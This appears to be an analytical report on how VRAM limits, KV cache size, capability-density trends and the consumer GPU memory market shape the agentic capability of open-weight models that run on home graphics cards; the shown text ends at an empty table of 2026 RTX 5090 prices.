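# Projecting the agentic capability of AI models that run on consumer GPUs

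## What fits on a consumer GPU, and why it limits an agent

A consumer GPU is a graphics card for home computers, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 or RTX 5090. These cards can also run language models, and several AI developers release models small enough for a single card. How capable those models become over the next few years depends on how much memory the cards have and how much capability developers can fit into a model of a given size. Memory per card grows slowly. *Benchmarking Nvidia RTX 5090*, a blog post by nikolasent (2025), lists 11 GB for Nvidia's top gaming card of 2017 and 24 GB for those of 2020 and 2022, and the RTX 5090 has 32 GB. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) estimated that capability per unit of model size doubles about every 3.3 months. A projection for AI agents also has to allow for the memory that a long task takes up alongside the model.

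A developer cannot monitor or withdraw copies of a model that run on private machines, as the UK's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* People who study AI risk therefore care which agents can run outside data centers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that the risks spread across borders and that nobody can reverse a release.

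### Parameters, memory and speed

A language model consists mostly of parameters, also called weights, which are numbers learned in training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. The model runs quickly only if it and its working data fit in the GPU's own memory, called VRAM.

Developers usually publish parameters at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. At that precision, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 GB, far more than any of the cards above can hold. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, usually about four, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. At four bits, or half a byte, the same model would take up 13.5 GB. Actual files are larger because they also hold scaling factors and often keep sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. The four-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model that the Chinese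 company Alibaba released in August 2026, takes up around 17 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*.

Size also affects speed. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and for each token the card must read every parameter used in the calculation from VRAM. The RTX 5090 reads about 1.8 terabytes a second. If it has to read 17 GB for each token, it can generate at most roughly 105 tokens a second, unless the software uses a shortcut such as predicting several tokens at once.

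A mixture-of-experts model gets around this limit by using only some of its parameters for each token, whereas a dense model uses all of them. Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines, has 26 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active. It generates around 200 tokens a second on two RTX 3090s, a card from 2020, according to Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen team publishes both kinds of model. AI Beat (2026) compares two of its Qwen3.6 models, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and a dense model with 27 billion.

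A model's total parameter count determines whether it fits on the card, and its active parameter count determines how fast it runs. Mixture-of-experts models run faster than dense models with the same total but tend to score lower, which is a drawback when memory is the scarce resource.

A model too large for the graphics card can still run if part of it stays in the computer's ordinary memory, which is called offloading. Axel Labs' *Unmodified 748B DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one RTX 4090* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which the company ran a model with 748 billion parameters at 79 tokens a second in its own demonstration. The graphics card was a consumer product, but the machine also had a server processor and used 468 GiB of ordinary memory. For a normal home computer, the useful limit is still what fits in VRAM, the card's own memory.

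### What an agent adds

An AI agent is a language model in a loop with software tools. *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on the cost of coding agents, describes the usual cycle. The model searches a file, edits it or runs a command, and the software adds the result to the conversation. The model then picks its next action, and the cycle repeats until it judges the task complete. Agentic capability is the ability to finish many-step tasks this way, using the results to correct course. It depends on per-step reliability, the probability that the agent gets a given step right, because one uncorrected mistake can make all the later steps wrong. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards* summarizes the finding that models are less reliable on projects with many steps.

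The loop also runs a lot of text through the model. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight leading models as they fixed real software bugs, with the full history going back into the model every round. The agents used about 1,000 times as many tokens as models that answered coding questions or chatted about code. Most of these tokens are the same text being processed again, so memory use does not rise a thousandfold. If each round adds 1,000 tokens, the model has processed about 1.3 million tokens after 50 rounds, but the card only has to hold the 50,000-token history.

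It holds them in the KV cache. For each token, the model's attention layers (the parts that relate a token to earlier ones) compute two lists of numbers, called keys and values. The card keeps these lists so that the model need not compute them afresh for every new token. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives the size of the cache in bytes as

2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number

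where the 2 stands for keys and values, and the KV heads are the separate sets of keys and values within a layer. Everything except the number of tokens is fixed once the developer has designed the model and the user has chosen a precision. An agent's cache therefore grows in a straight line with its history, and on a full card each extra gigabyte of history displaces a gigabyte of model.

### Epoch AI's memory budget

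In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI worked out how large a model fits on one card. It wanted to measure lag, the months between a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) reaching a score and a model that fits a consumer GPU reaching it; its estimate was 6 to 12 months on average. The budget has three terms:

VRAM = weights + KV cache + overhead

Epoch AI assumed that the weights take 0.54 bytes per parameter, which is typical of four-bit models. It put the cache for 8,000 tokens at about 6.6 GiB, at 8 bits per number, and software overhead at about 2 GiB. (A GiB is 1.07 GB.) By Epoch AI's conversion, a 24 GB card has 22.37 GiB. The cache and overhead take 8.6 GiB of that, leaving 13.8 GiB, which holds about 27 billion parameters. A 32 GB card has 29.80 GiB, which leaves 21.2 GiB for weights. That is enough for 42 billion parameters, which Epoch AI rounds down to about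 40 billion.

The conversion slightly underestimates the card's memory. The dashboard in the Axel Labs demonstration shows 24.0 GiB on an RTX 4090, and the additional 1.6 GiB would hold another 3 billion parameters. However, the figure of 0.54 bytes per parameter may be too low, which would overestimate how many parameters fit. Qwen3.8-27B takes 17 GB, or 0.63 bytes per parameter.

The assumption that matters most for agents is the length of 8,000 tokens, which is enough for a chat but short for an agent. Epoch AI noted that reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, could already average 20,000 tokens of output. It put the cache at that length at about 15 GiB, which leaves 5.4 GiB for weights on the 24 GB card, or about 11 billion parameters, and 12.8 GiB on the 32 GB card, or about 25 billion. At the same memory use per token, a history of about 27,000 tokens would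 fill the 24 GB card and leave no room for a model.

Epoch AI's cache figure, almost 900,000 bytes per token, is high even for models of its time. If it held for all models, useful agents on home computers would hardly be possible. The formula above gives 327,680 bytes for Llama-3-70B, a much larger model from 2024, at 16 bits, and half as much at the 8 bits Epoch AI used. Epoch AI's figure is about five times the 8-bit result, probably because Epoch AI assumed a design in which every attention head keeps its own keys and values, whereas Llama 3 shares them among groups of heads.

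Newer hybrid designs go further by letting most layers keep a record of fixed size, however long the text. *ZGCM-1* (2026) compares three models of about 7.4 billion parameters at 256,000 tokens. The model with full attention in every layer needs 32 GiB of cache, while the two hybrids need 7 and 5 GiB. Qwen3.8-27B is also a hybrid. Qwen's model card lists 64 layers, of which only 16 keep a growing cache, each with 4 KV heads of dimension 256. At 16 bits per value, the cache grows by 65,536 bytes per token, so 20,000 tokens take 1.2 GiB instead of 15 GiB.

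The table repeats the calculation with this smaller cache, keeping Epoch AI's other assumptions. The last two rows slightly underestimate the cache needed by models much larger than 27 billion parameters, which would normally use more per token.

| History and cache design | Cache | Parameters on a 24 GB card | Parameters on a 32 GB card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens, Epoch AI's assumption | 6.6 GiB | 27 billion | 40 billion |
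| 20,000 tokens, Epoch AI's assumption | 15 GiB | 11 billion | 25 billion |
| 20,000 tokens, Qwen3.8-27B's design | 1.2 GiB | 38 billion | 53 billion |
| 100,000 tokens, Qwen3.8-27B's design | 6.1 GiB | 28 billion | 43 billion |

The first and last rows are nearly the same, so Epoch AI's ceilings of 27 and 40 billion parameters, which it derived for a short chat, are also reasonable for a 2026 agent with a history of about 100,000 tokens.

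Memory still limits long tasks. With 17 GB of weights and 2 GiB of overhead, Qwen3.8-27B leaves room on a 24 GB card for about 74,000 tokens of history stored at 16 bits, or twice that at 8 bits. A 32 GB card has room for about 196,000 at 16 bits. Qwen ran several of its coding-agent tests with a window of 256,000 tokens. An agent running on a 24 GB RTX 4090 therefore has a shorter context window than the one that earned those scores, and its weights are more heavily compressed if the tests used the unquantized model. Stronger quantization, a smaller cache or offloading can save more memory, but each reduces quality or speed.

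### From parameters to effective size

The number of parameters that fit says little about capability by itself, because a model from 2026 does far more with 27 billion parameters than one from 2023 did. Xiao and colleagues account for this with two definitions. A model's effective parameter size is the number of parameters that a fixed reference model would need to match its score. Its capability density is the effective size divided by the actual size. A model with 27 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 54 billion has a density of 2. Rearranging the definition gives

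effective size on a card = capability density × parameters that fit

The equation is true by definition, and it puts the two trends in the same units. Moving from a 24 GB card to a 32 GB one raises the second factor from 27 to 40 billion, or by about half. If density doubles every 3.3 months, it gives the same gain in under two months. At that rate, density would double more than three and a half times in a year, multiplying effective size by 12 on the same card. Memory on top gaming cards doubled only about one and a half times in eight years, from 11 GB in 2017 to 32 GB in 2025.

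Almost all of the projected growth thus comes from density, and so does most of the uncertainty. Xiao and colleagues estimated density from five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and short programming problems, none of which requires a model to carry a task through dozens of steps. A model could match a much larger one on these benchmarks and still be a worse agent. Some agentic tasks may also require a minimum number of parameters, however well developers train the model. For those tasks, no gain in density could make up for a card too small to hold that many parameters.

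## Trend fits of capability per parameter

Xiao and colleagues call the growth of capability density the "densing law." They posted a first version of their paper in December 2024 and published a longer one in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. Whether the law can support a projection for agents depends first on how they converted benchmark scores into parameter counts.

### From a score to an effective size

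The researchers needed a yardstick, so they trained a family of small reference models with 0.005 to 0.8 billion parameters and set the density of that family to 1. They then fitted two curves. The first relates a model's size to its loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the correct answers to the test questions, so that lower is better:

L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β)

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The constants a, b, α and β are fitted to data. The first term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the second shrinks as it trains on more text.

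The second curve relates loss to score. Scores stay near the level of guessing at high loss, climb as loss falls, and flatten out near the maximum, so the researchers used a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve). To find a model's effective size, they used this curve to convert its score to a loss, then used the first curve to convert that loss to the N that a reference model would need if it had trained on 1 trillion tokens. The model's density is its effective size divided by its actual size.

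As an example with invented constants, suppose the first curve is L = N^(−0.25) + 0.1, where L is the loss, N is in billions and 0.1 is the contribution of 1 trillion training tokens. Suppose the second curve gives the score in percent as 100 / (1 + e^(5(L − 0.7))). A model with 5 billion parameters scores 60%, which corresponds to a loss of 0.619 on the second curve. Subtracting 0.1 leaves 0.519, and N^(−0.25) equals 0.519 when N is about 14. The model performs like a reference model with 14 billion parameters, so its density is about 2.8. The table repeats these steps for higher scores.

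| Score | Loss | Effective size | Density of a model with 5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.619 | 14 billion | 2.8 |
| 70% | 0.531 | 29 billion | 5.8 |
| 80% | 0.423 | 92 billion | 18 |
| 90% | 0.261 | 1,500 billion | 300 |

Raising the score from 60% to 70% doubles the effective size, while raising it from 80% to 90% multiplies it by 16. Above about 95%, the equations have no solution, because no reference model of any size would reach that score when trained on 1 trillion tokens. The real constants are different, but the real curves flatten in the same way, so density estimates become very sensitive to small score differences near the top of a benchmark. Xiao and colleagues recognize that models soon do well on any fixed set of tests, and they call for replacing the benchmarks regularly.

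### The trend in the best models

The preprint covers 29 open-weight base models, which have finished their main training on text but have not been further trained to follow instructions. The earliest, Meta's Llama-1 from February 2023, had a density below 0.1. Google's Gemma-2-9B, from June 2024, reached about 3. That is at least a thirtyfold increase, or five doublings, in 16 months.

Xiao and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the highest density that any model had reached by each date:

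ln(ρmax) = At + B

Here t is the number of days since Llama-1 came out, and A is about 0.007 per day. Dividing ln 2 by 0.007 gives a doubling time of 99 days, or about 3.3 months. The journal version extends the series to 51 models and April 2025, with a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's news item *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. The longer doubling time lowers annual growth slightly, from about twelvefold to elevenfold.

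The team attributes most of the growth to more and better training data. Llama-1 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3, 14 months later, on 15 trillion. Since the reference models always get 1 trillion tokens, a developer can raise the density of a model by training it on more tokens without changing its size. People who download the model benefit because the developer has paid for the training. But such large increases in data are hard to repeat. Two more at the same rate would have taken developers past 1,700 trillion tokens by August 2026, and the Tsinghua team notes that the supply of public data can barely keep pace with demand. Further doublings of density have to come increasingly from better data, architectures and training methods.

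Investment seems to matter too. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, Xiao and colleagues estimated that capability per parameter doubled about every 144 days before the release of ChatGPT and every 95 days after it. They expect the growth to last for "a considerable period" because better models attract more investment. This argument is economic and doesn't include an estimate of how much capability a parameter can ultimately hold.

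Compressing a large model has usually produced a small one with less capability per parameter. Pruning removes parts of a network, and distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Xiao and colleagues compared several models that Meta, Nvidia and Google had made in these ways with the larger models they came from. Only Gemma-2-9B had more capability per parameter than its original, Gemma-2-27B. The small Llama models derived from Llama-3.1-8B all had less than it did. The researchers suspect that the compressed models had too little training after compression. This evidence from 2024 suggests that the owner of a consumer GPU gains more from a new model trained thoroughly at 27 billion parameters than from an older, larger model compressed to that size.

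*Two-Year-Old Chinese Forecast Gains Global Consensus*, an online summary by Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing, reports a check of the trend on MMLU-CF, a version of MMLU built to keep test questions out of training data. The fit had an R² (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) of 0.953, compared with 0.934 on the original five benchmarks. This supports exponential growth but doesn't confirm the 3.5-month doubling time, because R² doesn't measure how fast the growth is. The summary gives no separate doubling time for MMLU-CF.

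The same summary cites two other results as independent confirmation. One is an estimate by the AI evaluator METR that the length of tasks leading models can complete doubles every 88.6 days. METR's trend does not hold model size fixed, and it measures hours of work, so the similar doubling time is not evidence about capability per parameter. The other is a Meta model from April 2026 that matched the company's Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the training compute. This compares only two models, and it measures training compute rather than parameters.

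### Applying the trend to a consumer card

Xiao and colleagues combined the growth of density with the growth of computing power at a fixed price, which doubles about every 2.1 years. They calculated that the effective model size on a chip of constant price doubles every 88 days. For a consumer card, the slower growth of VRAM has to replace the growth of computing power. The doubling time is then about 94 days, only slightly shorter than the 99 days from density alone.

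It is less certain that the density figure applies to models of 27 or 40 billion parameters. The trend line is fitted to the record holders, and a record can only stay the same or rise, so part of the good fit comes from the method. Following the best models is still reasonable here, because people can choose which model to download. But the record holders in 2024 were small. The densest models included Gemma-2-9B and the team's own MiniCPM-3-4B, while Gemma-2-27B was less dense than Gemma-2-9B. The method assumes that models of different sizes have the same density if developers build them the same way and train them fully. Xiao and colleagues attribute the lower density of very large models, such as Llama-3.1-405B, to incomplete training. If developers keep training their smaller models more thoroughly, a trend set by models of 4 to 9 billion parameters will overstate the gains on a 24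 GB card.

The first curve, from size to loss, is also extrapolated far beyond the reference models. The largest of these has 0.8 billion parameters, while Gemma-2-9B has an effective size of about 27 billion, 34 times as many. In the invented example, lowering α from 0.25 to 0.20 while leaving the curve's value at 0.8 billion parameters unchanged would double the effective size at a score of 60%, from 14 to 28 billion, and shorten the doubling time from 3.3 months to 2.6. Xiao and colleagues tested the second curve, from loss to score, by fitting it on models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, and it correctly predicted the scores of two models with tens of billions. That test starts from a known loss, so it does not establish whether the first curve holds that far beyond 0.8 billion parameters.

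Each time density doubles, effective sizes move further beyond the reference models that were actually trained. Suppose density was 3 in June 2024 and doubled every 3.5 months. By August 2026 it would be about 520, and a model with 27 billion parameters, such as Qwen3.8-27B, would have an effective size of 14 trillion. Nobody has trained such a reference model, which would be more than 17,000 times as large as the largest one in the study. It would also be unusual for its size, with only 1 trillion tokens of training text. An effective size of 14 trillion therefore does not mean that a home computer can match a frontier model of that size, which would be trained on far more data. Effective size is useful for comparing models over time, but it cannot be compared with the actual parameter counts of today's large models.

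Xiao and colleagues fitted their trend to base models. They left out models with instruction training because that training may include material similar to the tests, and because its quality varies for reasons unrelated to the base model. Excluding them is sensible for comparing base models, but developers teach models much of their tool use and error correction during this later training, which the trend does not cover. Agents could therefore improve faster or slower than the trend, depending on how much small models gain from instruction training.

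Contamination, meaning test questions in the training data, could also inflate scores. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that many developers mix question-and-answer data into the main training, but leave the problem to future work. The effect depends on when the model saw the questions. Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget About Data Contamination?*, found that models can forget even text that appeared 144 times in their training data when that data exceeded five times the Chinchilla level, the most efficient amount for a given training budget (roughly 20 tokens per parameter). Today's small models far exceed that threshold. Llama-3-8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, is at more than 90 times the Chinchilla level. *The Contamination Paradox* also starts from evidence that leaked tests raise scores in some training runs but hardly affect heavily trained models. Early leaks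 are therefore probably a small problem for the models that set the density record. Question-and-answer data added near the end of training remains a concern because the model has little time to forget it. Developers can also raise scores without any leak by training models on questions in the same format as the tests.

Two outside researchers, Benjamin and Lawrence, call the densing law paper "very suspect" in a footnote to *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, their post checking Bojie Li's 2026 study of that name, which found no growth per parameter in recall of rare facts. They object that Xiao and colleagues calibrated density on tiny in-house models, did not control for obvious confounds and made statistical choices that inflate the significance of the result, though they do not say which choices. They also ask whether the trend could come simply from developers training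 small models with more and more compute. The growth in training data from Llama-1 to Llama-3 suggests that this explains a large part of the trend. Benjamin and Lawrence nevertheless accept that scores on tests such as MMLU have often improved dramatically at a fixed size, and they do not regard the law as refuted in general.

For reasoning models, Xiao and colleagues themselves suggest replacing parameters with inference compute, the amount of calculation a model needs to answer. A model with 27 billion parameters that writes 20,000 tokens does about as much calculation as one with 270 billion that writes 2,000, but counting only parameters makes the smaller model look ten times as efficient. Density remains relevant on a home computer, where memory is the main limit, but long answers also take time. At the RTX 5090's theoretical speed of about 105 tokens a second for the 27-billion-parameter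 model, 20,000 tokens take more than three minutes, and an agent may need to reason at many of its steps.

### Slower trends in training compute and price

Other researchers have measured how fast AI becomes more efficient in its use of computation or money, and they found much lower rates. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates, from models released between 2012 and 2023, that better algorithms halve the training compute needed for a given level of performance about every 8 months. This is an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year.

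A more recent figure is close to theirs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That averages to a factor of 2.5 a year, or a halving about every 9 months.

These rates are not directly comparable with density. When a developer divides a training budget optimally between a larger model and more text, the number of parameters grows roughly with the square root of the compute. A gain of 2.8 times a year in compute therefore reduces the size needed for the same performance by only about 1.7 times a year, so capability per parameter doubles every 16 months. The densing law's growth of eleven times a year is much faster. Training small models for longer can explain some of the difference,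 because it uses extra compute to save parameters. Training data that resembles the benchmarks may explain more of it. Progress may also have sped up, since Ho and colleagues' series ends just as the densing law's begins.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated how quickly the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell between April 2024 and the autumn of 2025. It calculated each model's cost by multiplying the number of tokens the model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token. Among the models with the best combinations of price and score, the cost fell by a factor of 5.3 per year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and by a factor of 11.7 per year on competition mathematics.

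Closed models can become cheaper because their owners accept lower profits, so the researchers also looked at open-weight models, which any company can host. Their costs fell by factors of 4.6 and 4.7 a year on the two sets of questions. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they estimated that algorithmic progress cut costs by a factor of about 3 a year, with 90% confidence intervals of roughly 1.5 to 7 on the science questions and 1.4 to 8 on the mathematics. Both upper limits are below the densing law's elevenfold growth.

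Much of the discrepancy probably comes from using the price per token. Xiao and colleagues supported their law with the price per million tokens for models at least as good as GPT-3.5, which fell from $20 in December 2022 to $0.075 in August 2024. Newer models write many more tokens before they answer, which adds to the cost of completing a benchmark and to the time a user waits at home, but not to the price per token.

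The estimated fall in prices also depends heavily on whether only the best models are counted. When Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues included every open-weight model, the cost of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, more slowly than hardware prices. They suggest that many developers were optimizing for other things, such as speed. They also found that prices fell by a factor of 1.7 a year for the weakest group of models on GPQA-Diamond and by a factor of 31 a year for the strongest.

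The table gives all the estimates as growth per year. For density, growth means more capability per parameter. For the others, it means the same result takes less compute, time or money.

| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, preprint | Parameters for a given score | 2023–2024 | 12 times | 3.3 months |
| Xiao and colleagues, journal version | Parameters for a given score | 2023–2025 | 11 times | 3.5 months |
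| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a given performance | 2012–2023 | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Training time to GPT-2's loss | 2019–2026 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of a given score, open-weight models, without hardware gains | 2024–2025 | About 3 times | 7 to 8 months |

Density is the right measure of what fits on a card, and the slower figures do not show otherwise. They do make it unlikely that algorithms alone double density every 3.5 months. The rest of the growth depends on developers spending more to train small models and on small models reasoning at greater length, and neither can keep increasing at the same pace forever.

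### Whether efficiency gains depend on scale

Small models might also benefit less from new algorithms than large ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold algorithmic gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models, removed one innovation at a time and measured how much more compute a model needed to reach the same loss. Together, the innovations reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9, although multiplying their separate savings would give 21.7. Including other studies' estimates for better data, better tokenization and mixture-of-experts designs raised the total to only about 76.

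The researchers then trained models of different sizes and found that most of the savings did not grow with compute. The main exception was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to Transformers, the design behind current language models. A Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower loss, which takes more training. A change in how developers divide a compute budget between model size and data had a smaller effect.

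Extending these curves to 2023 training budgets gave a total gain of 3,360 times, and the two scale-dependent changes accounted for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues concluded that developers with large budgets have gained much more from algorithmic progress than those with small ones.

This conflicts with the finding of Ho and colleagues, who allowed for such effects in some versions of their model and found them negligible. In their historical data, newer models usually also had more compute, so the two influences are hard to separate. The newer study used controlled experiments, which separate causes better, but its Transformers had at most 29 million parameters, and its estimate for 2023 extrapolates over several orders of magnitude. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and reasoning.

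Even if the conclusion is right, it is less relevant to consumer GPUs than it seems, because "small" in this study refers to the training budget. The study takes 1.3 × 10^22 arithmetic operations as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023. By a common rule of thumb, training compute is 6 times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 27 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, as many as Llama-3, would therefore take 2.4 × 10^24 operations, almost 200 times that budget. So a model that fits on one graphics card can still be trained with plenty of compute, and its developer can use innovations that only help at scale. The people at a disadvantage are those who want to train a model from scratch with little money.

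Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues also find that when some innovations depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the model chosen for comparison. They give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each with a larger training budget than the last. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary Transformers, because they are always twice as efficient as those. This matters for the densing law, which also compares every model with one fixed family. If additional parameters improve newer models more than they improve the reference models, part of the growth in density reflects the choice of reference models.

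### Estimates for agents

None of these studies gives a rate for agents on a fixed number of parameters. *The Price of Progress* came closest because it included SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs in open-source software. The estimated cost of a given score fell by a factor of 4.7 a year, but the estimate uses only 13 data points. Its 90% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the cost may have risen. Almost all the models were closed, and the researchers could not make a separate estimate for open-weight ones.

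The scores themselves show a clearer trend. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) fitted a trend to 14 results on SWE-bench Verified from October 2024 to July 2026. The odds of solving a task, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, rose by a factor of 5.8 per year. At that rate, an agent that solves half the tasks improves to about 85% in a year. But the fit follows leading models of any size, so it doesn't show how much of this progress would carry over to models small enough to run on a consumer GPU. It also combines results reported by developers with independent tests.

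In *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), Tan, Cui and colleagues argue that models of intermediate size are best at spotting attacks. They reason that a larger model has learned more about normal text, so it internally corrects a suspicious input and loses the signal. In a family of models trained on the same data, they found that the internal representations of normal and malicious web inputs became more alike as size increased. Scores on a security benchmark also peaked at a middle size, but that comparison covered only 12 models, which differed in much more than size. The formula that predicts a peak depends on an assumption that the researchers state openly. Although the title suggests a version of the law for security work, the study contains no doubling time because the researchers did not measure how performance at a given size changes over time. Judging whether an input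 is an attack is also a much narrower task than carrying out a long job.

A density trend for agents would be possible to estimate. Researchers would need to run many open-weight models of different sizes and dates through the same agentic benchmark, with the same software around them, and fit

log-odds of success = c + s × log2(N) + r × t

where s is the gain from doubling the number of parameters and r is the gain per month at a fixed size. The doubling time of density is then s / r. If doubling the parameters raised the log-odds by 0.5 and each month raised them by 0.1, density would double every five months. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* applied the same kind of fit to rare facts. No one appears to have published one for agentic tasks.

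## The market record of consumer GPU memory

How many parameters fit on a consumer card depends on what hardware companies sell and what people can afford. The table lists Nvidia's top gaming card of each generation since 2017, with AMD and Intel cards for comparison. Prices are US list prices at launch.

| Card | On sale | Memory | Launch price | Price per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti | March 2017 | 11 GB | $699 | $64 |
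| Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti | September 2018 | 11 GB | $999 | $91 |
| Nvidia RTX 3090 | September 2020 | 24 GB | $1,499 | $62 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | October 2022 | 24 GB | $1,599 | $67 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | January 2025 | 32 GB | $1,999 | $62 |
| AMD RX 6900 XT | December 2020 | 16 GB | $999 | $62 |
| AMD RX 7900 XTX | December 2022 | 24 GB | $999 | $42 |
| AMD RX 9070 XT | March 2025 | 16 GB | $599 | $37 |
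| Intel Arc A770 | October 2022 | 16 GB | $349 | $22 |
| Intel Arc B580 | December 2024 | 12 GB | $249 | $21 |

Nvidia's top card went from 24 GB to 32 GB in 52 months. The doubling time is the time elapsed divided by the number of doublings:

52 / log2(32 / 24) = 52 / 0.415 ≈ 125 months

That is a little over ten years. Nvidia had not released a gaming card with more memory by early December 2026, and counting up to that date raises the figure to about 15 years. The longer figure is somewhat unfair because the period it covers ends partway through a product cycle.

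If the period starts in 2017 instead, memory doubles about every five years, because the period then includes the jump from 11 to 24 GB in 2020. Part of that jump was a change of product name, since Nvidia already sold a 24 GB card in 2018, the $2,499 Titan RTX, which the RTX 3090 replaced at the top of the range. The choice of start year hardly affects the projection. Effective size on a card doubles every 94 days if memory doubles every five years, and every 96 days if memory doubles every ten.

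Between 2017 and 2025, the memory and launch price of Nvidia's top card both grew 2.9 times. After US inflation of roughly 30%, the price per gigabyte fell modestly, but most of the extra memory came from selling a more expensive card. AMD and Intel charge less per gigabyte, but neither has matched the RTX 5090's 32 GB in a gaming card, and AMD's top model went from 24 GB back to 16 GB in 2025.

### Why cards have so little memory

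A graphics processor has a fixed number of data lines to its memory, and each memory chip normally uses 32 of them. The RTX 5090 has 512 lines, enough for 16 chips. It uses GDDR7 chips that hold 2 GB each, for a total of 32 GB. The RTX 5080 has 256 lines, so it has eight chips and 16 GB.

A manufacturer can add memory by using chips that hold more or by widening the connection between the processor and memory, which takes a larger and more expensive processor. It can also mount a second set of chips on the back of the board, each sharing a set of lines with a chip on the front. Nvidia did this for the RTX 3090, which has 24 chips of 1 GB. When 2 GB chips became available, Nvidia put 12 on the front of the RTX 4090's board and none on the back, which simplified the card but kept its memory at 24 GB.

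With the 3 GB GDDR7 chips that now exist, the RTX 5090's layout would hold 48 GB and the RTX 5080's would hold 24 GB. Nvidia's professional RTX PRO 6000 uses the same processor design as the RTX 5090 but has 96 GB, with 3 GB chips on both sides of the board. The design can therefore support three times as much memory as the consumer RTX 5090 has.

Cost explains some of the difference. A 3 GB chip reportedly costs two to three times as much as a 2 GB chip, which makes it 33% to 100% more expensive per gigabyte (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPUs are reportedly ready, but stuck in limbo*).

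Demand from data centers pushes up the price of all memory. Data centers' AI accelerators mostly use other kinds of memory chip, but those chips compete with graphics memory for the same manufacturing capacity, as TechSpot's *PC Partner warns entry-level GPU shortages will get worse* (2026) explains. PC Partner, which owns the card brands Zotac, Inno3D and Manli, sold fewer graphics cards in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but its average price was 10.7% higher and its net profit more than doubled.

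Nvidia also has a commercial reason to reserve large memory for professional cards. Businesses will pay much more for it than gamers will, and a cheap card with 96 GB would take sales from the expensive one. *Claude* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an analysis written by Anthropic's AI model of the same name, sorts the public evidence on whether Nvidia has acted on this reason into established facts, press reports, rumors and inferences. The established facts include a February 2026 warning from Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, that gaming supply would be "very tight" for a couple of quarters. Data centers brought in about 93% of Nvidia's revenue in a recent quarter. The list price of the RTX PRO 6000 rose from $8,565 to $16,000 during 2026, which is far more than the memory could have cost, according to the analysis. Nvidia's game-streaming service uses RTX 5080-class processors with 48 GB each,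 three times as much as the retail card.

None of this proves that Nvidia created the scarcity on purpose, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled that it did. Nvidia blames a worldwide memory shortage. A related lawsuit accuses the memory makers Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron of conspiring over supply. On November 14, 2026, a US federal court let that case proceed, which means only that the accusation is plausible enough to examine. Whether the scarcity is deliberate matters to a projection mainly because it affects how long the scarcity will last. A chip shortage ends when factories expand, whereas a pricing strategy could continue until a competitor offers more memory for less.

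### The shortage of 2026

Buyers had expected a "Super" version of the RTX 50 series with 3 GB memory chips in 2026, including a 24 GB card priced well below the RTX 5090. Morales reported that by July the cards were said to be ready but on hold because of memory prices. They had not appeared by late November. Hetzscholdt's analysis also cites reports from distributors that Nvidia cut its supply of gaming cards by 30–40% in the first half of the year, a figure Nvidia has not confirmed.

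RTX 5090 prices rose steeply in the autumn. The US figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*. The German figures come from TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026) and WinFuture's *Nach RTX 5090* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Country | Price of an RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
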